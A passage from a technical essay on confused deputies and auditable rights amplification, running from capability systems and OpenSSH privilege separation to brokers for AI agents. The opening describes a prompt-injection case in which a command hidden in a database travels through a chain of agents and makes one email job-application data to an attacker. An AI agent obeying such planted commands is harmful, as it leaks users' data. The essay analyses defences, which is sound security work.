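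The most serious criticism from 2026 concerns agents that call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on arguments. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The first agent got the data from the second and had its quarantined model summarise them. It then put the summary into a written instruction for the third agent, which could send messages. An attacker had hidden a command in the database. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a line of code that emailed the data to the attacker.

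Every agent had followed its own program, but untrusted text had become a trusted request as it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, if the agents can carry out certain simple combinations of requests. In their repair, an agent sends its instruction and its data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate protection for each agent, and zero with the repair. On the industrial tasks, the repair lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

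Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, needs less from the model and would fit easily into a broker. Before the model reads any untrusted text, it must list all the actions that would change anything. Ordinary code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or other important argument appears exactly in the user's request, or if the user confirms it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks. Untrusted text can also still affect the body of a message.

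The company could combine either design with its ticket broker. The interpreter would send the origin of each argument along with the handle, and the broker could let the agent read any ticket in A but post a comment only where Alice had asked for one. This works only if the model cannot write the origin labels itself. The reviewer would have to read the interpreter as well as the broker.

### A broker that holds every key

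If every tool goes through one broker, that broker becomes a deputy with more authority than any of the tool servers had. Hartman's article gives two examples of such concentrated authority. In March 2026 attackers put credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for dozens of AI services. The theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. The other is Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, a security service with access to all its customers' cloud accounts. In 2024 two instructors reported that it could, under certain conditions, disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders.

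Hartman uses these cases to argue for adopting a broker, but they also show the danger of relying on one. LiteLLM held keys and passed requests along, as a broker does. In his draft, Hartman suggests that a provider could run one broker for many customers, which would put it in much the same position as Defender. He rates an attack on the part that holds the credentials as critical, the only threat to get that rating.

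Suppose 20 tool servers each hold the credential for one service, and attackers have an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking into each server in a year. On average they gain 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 services a year. If one broker holds all 20 credentials and has the same 1 per cent risk, the average is still 0.2. The chance of losing any credentials falls from about 18 per cent to 1 per cent, but a successful attack exposes all 20 services. Since concentration alone does not change the average, the case for a broker depends largely on making it harder to attack than an ordinary tool server.

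Hartman's main reply is to separate the approver, which approves requests, from the credential holder, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker the other. This helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who controls the approver does not need to read the credentials. He can approve a request from any agent he also controls, and the credential holder will issue the token. The credential holder is itself a deputy that relies entirely on the approvals it receives. An attacker who controls the credential holder can copy credentials as it uses them, a risk that Hartman accepts as unavoidable.

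A better reply is that a broker can be simple. It need not contain a language model, and Hartman forbids it to base approval on the agent's written justification for access. An attacker therefore cannot talk the broker into approving a request, though the broker also loses a clue about who wanted the action. A broker that makes the calls itself is harder to keep simple, because it must understand every service's requests and replies. Agentgateway (2026) warns that this pattern is much easier to describe than to build. A company can instead run a small broker for each service, so that a fault in the ticket broker exposes only tickets.

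Limiting the broker to tokens for particular users reduces the damage further, but the authorisation server that issues them can still issue one for any user. Most companies already have to protect such a server because it handles ordinary logins. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that people sign limited mandates for their agents and that the agents' keys stay in hardware. If the ticketing system checked Alice's signature itself, an attacker who controlled the broker could not forge a mandate from her, but could still misuse one she had signed.

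These measures fail if the agent can bypass the broker. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets in an improvised way, so an old administrator token may well remain in a settings file that the agent can read. Hartman recommends blocking direct connections from agents to the services, and comparing each service's log with the broker's to find calls the broker did not authorise.

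## What makes an amplification step auditable

In the ticket broker, Hydra's templates and the mint's unsealer, the caller identifies the object and something else supplies the authority. Hardy blamed a similar separation for the loss of the billing file. If he was right, designers need a good reason to build in such a separation.

### Does a sealed box repeat Hardy's mistake?

According to C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification*, most capability systems support some form of amplification, so the question affects most of them. Lemmer-Webber (2020) raised it in *Musing on the key metaphor*, arguing that a house key can never be a true capability because it is a case of rights amplification. The house's location designates the house, and the key supplies the authority to enter. A true capability would be a key that teleported its holder into a sealed building.

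Miller and colleagues warn that when designators and authorities take separate paths through a system, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies. They rate access lists as a "danger" in this respect, separate keys as "better" and object capabilities as "best". A sealed box and its unsealer work much like a lock and key, so adding them to a capability system seems to be a step down from "best" to "better". The argument goes like this:

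1. A deputy can become confused when a caller designates an object and the deputy's own authority opens it.
2. In the mint, the caller's purse supplies the box, and the mint's unsealer opens it.
3. The mint can therefore become a confused deputy.

If a purse manager opened every purse that callers passed to it, a customer with a deposit-only reference could steal from the shop.

The mint also fails a simple test from Karp (2019), *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, even though it works as its author intended. In the test, Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's. Karp says the system has a confused-deputy vulnerability if Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions. In the mint, when Alice asks purse Y to take 30 from purse X, Y's code has to call X's *decr*, which Alice may not call herself. Every amplification step would fail the test, because its purpose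 is to add rights that the caller lacks. The test is useful for finding places to review, but it cannot separate sound steps from faulty ones.

A post in *Confused Deputy*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Fission, gives a finer test with two conditions: the designator does not carry all the authority needed, and the program uses its own permission implicitly. The attack on the billing file met both, but a sealed box meets only the first, because the mint's code has to name the unsealer it uses. Hardy wanted the same from his capability-based compiler, which would have to "explicitly designate that authority" when it wrote to the statistics file.

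The unsealer also opens only boxes from its own pair. This greatly reduces what a caller can reach by naming the wrong object:

| | Tymshare's compiler | The mint |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller supplies | Any text | A reference that she holds |
| What the deputy's authority covers | Every file in SYSX | Purses of one currency |
| What the caller can reach | Any file in SYSX whose name she learns | Purses of that currency that she can refer to |

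In the thread that Lemmer-Webber started, Karp and Jonathan Shapiro defended the metaphor of keys on similar grounds. Karp pointed out that a parking valet puts a tag with the car's number on each key. Shapiro argued that a key at least partly designates its lock by fitting it. An unsealer resembles Shapiro's key, but it fits every box made by its matching sealer, so it designates a kind of object, while the box designates a particular one.

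This defence fails if the program lets the box determine which unsealer to use. Suppose an arcade's program holds one unsealer for dollars and another for game tokens, and credits customers in dollars. It tries the dollar unsealer on each box and, if that fails, the token unsealer. When a customer offers a purse of tokens, the token unsealer opens the box, and the program takes 30 tokens and credits the customer with 30 dollars. Both unsealers appear by name in the code, but the customer's offer determined which one worked. Miller and colleagues suggest labelling each key with its purpose as soon as it arrives. The arcade's programmer could do this by writing a separate deposit procedure for each currency that uses only that currency's unsealer.

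The defence also fails if one sealer-unsealer pair seals everything a company owns, because its unsealer then has a scope as broad as the compiler's license. The Fission post mentions an edge case in which capabilities might still produce a confused deputy, depending on the exact rules for amplification. Naming the unsealer shows a reviewer where to look, but she still has to check whether it is the right one, what else it opens, and whether the caller was entitled to the result.

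### Finding every step

Places where authority grows are easiest to find if each step is explicit in the code. In Hardy's compiler, where the steps are not explicit, a reviewer would have to examine every line that opens a file. Every step needs to be marked. In Java, a search for doPrivileged finds the privileged blocks but misses a method like openFileFromRoot, which gains privileges through a shortcut.

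A step can be easy to find without a special word to mark it. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, present a subset of Java that works as a capability language. Their purse has no sealer. Slightly simplified, it takes money from another purse like this:

```
takeFrom(src, amount):
    require currency = src.currency
    require 0 ≤ amount ≤ src.balance
    require balance + amount is not too large to store
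    src.balance := src.balance − amount
    balance := balance + amount
```

Java lets code in a class use the private variables of any object of that class. A caller with a reference to *src* cannot change its balance directly, but this method can. The class therefore acts as the unsealer, and comparing the currencies is equivalent to matching a box to its pair. No keyword marks the step, but only code inside the class can perform it. The purse class and its small currency class total about 30 lines, so a reviewer can read all of the code.

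In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the whole application, not just those lines, to rule out reflection, which can give a program access to private variables, and native methods, which run outside Java's rules. Joe-E's designers removed both features so that she can rely on the boundary around the class.

The Joe-E purse suggests that a reviewer mainly needs a boundary around the code that can perform the step. Marking the step explicitly saves the reviewer work inside that boundary. This matters more when the boundary encloses more code, as in Java, where it enclosed the whole standard library.

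The reviewer can draw such a boundary only if she can list everyone who holds the means to amplify, such as a template, a brand or an unsealer. Otherwise, explicit amplification steps may occur in code she never thought to search. In Hydra, for example, a user who obtained a leaked template could apply it in their own program.

The list must also include anyone who can obtain the result. A KeyKOS creator may keep its brand private, but it gives complete control of a domain to any caller who presents a start key for that domain. Callers of the mint's *deposit* do not belong on the list, because they never receive *decr*.

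Joe-E makes these lists easier to check. Its verifier, which examines source code, rejects any global variable that contains a capability, because such a variable would make the capability available to every part of the program. Without these variables, the reviewer can follow references from one object to the next. Mettler and colleagues describe starting with everything a piece of code might reach, then narrowing the set by reading the classes along the way. In Miller's terms, the reviewer moves from the bound given by topology towards the bound given by behaviour.

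### Working out how far a step can reach

Once the reviewer has found a step, she must work out what it can affect. This is much easier if the step adds rights only to objects that the caller supplied. The version of loadFont that accepted a path lacked this property. The ticketing tool also lacked it, so a ticket number was enough to open B-17.

The rule becomes impractical if it covers everything a program uses while serving a request. Karp (2025) describes a system in which a user starts a transaction by listing resources, and nobody who processes the transaction may use any others. Alice asks Bob's backup service to copy one file to another, so she lists the two files. Bob's service relies on Carol's copying service, which is not on the list. Under a strict rule, Alice would have to know about Carol's service and list it too.

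Someone told Karp that "calling another service is not adding authority", which would exempt Carol's service from the rule. He suspected that this exemption might allow a confused deputy, and the suspicion is reasonable because Carol's service may hold authority that neither Alice nor Bob has. If Alice could name one of Carol's private files as the destination, the copying service might overwrite it.

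Hydra's designers avoided this difficulty by treating a procedure's own capabilities separately from its arguments. A procedure may bring capabilities for other services, which the reviewer can find in its capability list. The template adds rights only to arguments. It is therefore sensible to limit amplification to objects that the caller supplied, but too strict to limit everything a deputy does to those objects.

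The reviewer also needs to know which rights the step can add. It helps if the system fixes these in advance, and helps more if some rights can never be added. For example, a Hydra template without the modify right rules out any change to the caller's object. KeyKOS creators have no such limit because they always return complete control of a domain.

Joe-E uses types to impose similar limits. Mettler and colleagues describe a graphics program that accepts decoders from strangers. A decoder receives an array of bytes and returns an image, and the verifier confirms that the decoder cannot keep anything between calls. A faulty decoder can produce the wrong picture, but it cannot send a confidential one over the network. The reviewer can learn this from the decoder's interface, which declares a single method, and she relies on the verifier for the rest.

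The two limits work best together. If O is the set of objects that the caller supplied and R is the set of rights that the step can add, then the pairs of object and right that it can add directly lie within:

O × R

If a Hydra procedure receives two objects and its templates can add three rights, the reviewer has at most six object-right pairs to consider. If Tymshare's SYSX directory had contained 400 files, the compiler's license would have covered 400 pairs even though it added only the right to write, and each new file would have added another pair. The bound is less helpful if an added right gives access to further objects, as when a Hydra procedure opens a directory and loads capabilities for all the files in it.

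Limiting rights does little good by itself. Pillar Security's *Privilege Amplification via Confused-Deputy Agent*, an entry in a security vendor's catalogue of risks, describes a research assistant that is allowed to read all of an organisation's files so that it can index them. An analyst with no access to personnel records asks the assistant to summarise pay bands, and it does. Pillar Security points out that giving the agent its own, carefully limited identity does not prevent this. The agent's rights may suit indexing, but they are still too broad for this analyst.

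### How much code has the rights, and for how long

If the limits on objects and rights are loose, the reviewer has to read the code that runs with the added rights, so there should be as little of it as possible. Hardy's whole compiler ran with the license, including the code for debugging output, which didn't need it. Hydra's slow calls encouraged programmers to write large procedures, which also increased the amount of code running with added rights.

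An amplification step is also easier to audit if the added rights end with the call. Otherwise, the reviewer's list of holders may become wrong after she finishes it, as when a programmer wrote *decr* to the mint's log. In KeyKOS, an author who receives a service key to repair a domain can keep using it after the repair. Java's privileged blocks end promptly, but a block can return an open password file that the caller can keep reading.

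But a short duration cannot replace the other limits. A hijacked agent can read B-17 in a moment, so an administrator token that expires in 60 seconds would still allow the theft.

### What a log can add afterwards

Before a program runs, a reviewer can check the first six properties, at least in part, by reading the code, the templates and the configuration. In a system such as KeyKOS, where programs pass keys to each other as they run, she also has to keep the list of holders up to date.

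The last property that may make an amplification step auditable is that each use leaves a record. Without a good record, an investigator may investigate the wrong person, as with the log that named the administrator when Alice's agent opened B-17.

Unlike the other properties, a log shows only how the broker was used, not how it could have been used. If a log of 10,000 requests contains no access to project B, nobody used the broker to open B during that period, but someone might still have been able to. By the time an entry for B appears, the information has already been disclosed. A log can, however, reveal misuse that follows all the rules. If Alice asked only about a late delivery, an entry showing that her agent then read a customer's address in A-9 and posted a comment on A-3 would deserve attention. Someone reviewing the broker's code would not have predicted the supplier's instruction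 that caused this.

A log is good evidence only if somebody has checked the logging code beforehand. Mettler and colleagues illustrate this with a Joe-E log class that has one private variable and one operation, which adds text to the end of the log. A reviewer needs to read only that class to confirm that nobody can remove or change an entry. She reads the component that receives incoming requests to confirm that the server logs every one. She rules out false entries by checking that no other component can obtain a reference to the log.

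### The seven cases compared

In the following table, "enforced" means that something outside the program performing the step, such as a kernel, a language or another service, prevents violations. "Convention" means that the property depends on programmers or operators to comply. The broker is the version that uses a short-lived token limited to Alice's rights in one project.

| Case | Explicit step | Only the caller's objects | Fixed limit on rights | Known holders | Little code | Ends with the call | Record of use |
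|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | Absent | Absent | Enforced | Convention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ticket tool with an administrator token | Absent | Absent | Absent | Convention | Convention | Absent | Absent |
| Hydra's templates | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Convention | Convention | Enforced | Absent |
| KeyKOS's brands | Enforced | Enforced | Absent | Convention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
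| The mint's sealer and unsealer | Enforced | Enforced | Convention | Convention | Convention | Convention | Absent |
| Java's privileged blocks | Convention | Absent | Absent | Absent | Convention | Convention | Absent |
| The ticket broker | Convention | Enforced | Enforced | Convention | Convention | Enforced | Convention |

Hardy's compiler is rated "enforced" for its limit on rights because the license covered only writing in SYSX, though that was far too much authority. The mint's limit is a convention because its author chose to seal *decr* but could have sealed the balance itself. Hydra guarantees that added rights end with the call only if the caller clears the environment right.

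For the broker, "the caller's objects" means all the tickets in the project Alice chose, including ones she never mentioned. In the last column, "absent" means the published accounts describe no record of each use, except for the ticket tool, where it means the log records the wrong user.

No case is rated "enforced" for known holders, because holders can share the means of amplification. A Hydra type manager can give away a template, a KeyKOS creator can pass on its brand, and an administrator can copy a token into a settings file. The systems differ mainly in how much a reviewer must read to rule this out. She must read a dozen lines for the mint, but for a Hydra type whose builder keeps the type object in a catalogue, she must also read the procedures that manage catalogues.

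### Which properties are necessary

For a reviewer to find every step and say how far authority can grow there, the cases suggest three requirements:

```
findable   =  the holders are known
              and (the step is explicit or the code is short)

bounded    =  (the objects and the rights are both limited)
              or the code with the added rights is short

lasting    =  the added rights do not escape from that code

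auditable  =  findable and bounded and lasting
```

Auditing an amplification step therefore seems to require that the holders be known and that the rights not escape. The other properties can partly replace one another. The Joe-E purse needs no explicit mark because the reviewer can read both classes. Hydra's templates limit what a long procedure can do, so she can learn something useful about it without reading it. This kind of review doesn't need a record of use, although an investigator will want one later.

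Hardy's compiler fails the first requirement because it was not short and its steps were not explicit. Java's library fails it for the same reasons on a larger scale. KeyKOS fails the third requirement when a creator hands over a service key, and the reviewer must then also review whatever program receives it.

The ticketing tool, surprisingly, comes close to passing. It has one short function and one token, which need never leave the server. An auditable arrangement can still be a bad one, as this is, but a reviewer who looked at both the function and the configuration would quickly discover that every employee can read every ticket.

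A step can meet all these requirements and still be incorrect. The version of the mint that accepted negative amounts would meet them, and so could a broker that let a supplier's comment steer Alice's agent.

The seven properties also omit Hydra's test of the caller's rights. Without that test, a KeyKOS creator would open the shop's purse for a customer who is only allowed to deposit, even though the step is explicit, the customer supplied the purse, and the reviewer may know every holder of the brand. A designer should probably treat this test as an eighth property wherever callers can hold references that carry different rights.

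Even a correct step depends on the system beneath it. Mettler and colleagues point out that their purse would be unsafe on a server that saved only some of the changes from a payment. Suppose X holds 100, Y holds 20, and Y takes 30 from X. If the server saves Y's new balance but crashes before saving X's, the purses will hold a total of 150 after a restart instead of 120, even though the purse's 30 lines of code contain no mistake. Waterken, a server for web applications written mostly in Joe-E, avoids this by saving either every change or none, and a reviewer who relies on the purse must also trust the code that does this.

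### Evidence from real programs

The best-documented attempt to shrink the privileged part of a widely used program comes from OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers. Its server originally handled each connection in a process that kept full control of the machine, so a mistake anywhere in that process could give an attacker the same control.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes. One handles all the network traffic. Before login, it has no special privileges and can access only an empty directory. For any privileged operation, it must send a request to the other process, the monitor, which checks the request against a table. At first, the table permits only two kinds of request, each only once. It permits other kinds as the login proceeds. The monitor shuts down if it receives a request that the table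 does not permit.

The monitor is a deputy, and an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can choose which requests to send it. The kinds of request the monitor accepts limit what she can gain. For example, the unprivileged process can request a signature made with the server's private key, which proves the server's identity, but not the key itself.

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code on each side, including the libraries that the server uses:

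| Code | Lines | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without special privilege | 17,589 | 67.7% |
| Runs with special privilege | 8,391 | 32.3% |
| Part of the privileged code: the monitor | 900 | 3.5% |
| Part of the privileged code: OpenSSL, a cryptographic library | 4,109 | 15.8% |

Provos and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that only a third of the code now needs intensive auditing. If mistakes are spread fairly evenly, about two-thirds of them will no longer give an attacker extra privileges. A reviewer has to check more than the monitor's 900 lines, because the rest of the privileged code, almost half of which came from OpenSSL, can do just as much damage.

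They also examined five known flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries and found that the new design would have contained all five. Two became known after the researchers had designed the separation, so they could not have planned for them. The result fits the estimate but is a weak test of it, because five is a small sample. If each flaw had an independent 67.7 per cent chance of being in the unprivileged code, all five would be there about 14 per cent of the time.

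One of the five was in zlib, a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Separation still limited the damage, but that is a different benefit from helping reviewers find mistakes.

The researchers altered only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. In one test, logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. They report that the work left the code better organised and easier to audit, though they did not measure this. OpenSSH's documentation later described the separation as mandatory.

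Developers can also shrink the privileged code. According to slides from OpenBSD (2007), OpenSSH used to check login signatures with a general OpenSSL parser, which was nearly 300 lines long and handled data from people who had not yet logged in. In the design of Provos and colleagues, the monitor checks these signatures, so a flaw in such a parser could compromise the privileged process. OpenSSH's developers replaced the parser with a minimal version that accepts only fixed formats, and the slides list seven published flaws that OpenSSH avoided as a result. One objection is that a separate version misses later improvements to the original, but according to the slides, OpenSSH's version had needed no maintenance by 2007.

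Waterken contains about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java, less than a quarter of the total, can break Joe-E's guarantees, so it needs the same careful review as any Java program. Mettler and colleagues report that Joe-E's rules helped them during a security review of Waterken because they could concentrate on a small fraction of the code at a time.

This is an experience report by people with a stake in the result. Close, one of Joe-E's designers, was affiliated with Waterken. The reviewers also understood capabilities well, and Mettler and colleagues expect that most programmers would need training to get the same benefits. They do not say how many hours the review took or how many flaws it missed.

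The short figures also leave out tools that a reviewer has to trust. Joe-E's verifier must reject every forbidden feature, and its designers wrote more than 300 tests to check it. Someone must also decide which parts of Java's standard library are safe to use. Mettler and colleagues call this task high-risk, and one wrong decision could undermine conclusions about many classes.

None of this work tests directly whether people find more mistakes when the privileged part is small. Researchers could plant the same flaws in two versions of a program, one with its privileged steps scattered and one with them gathered in a small module. They could give the versions to comparable groups of reviewers and record the flaws found and the hours spent. Counting lines cannot replace such a test, because mistakes can go unnoticed even in short code, as happened for months with the published sealer.
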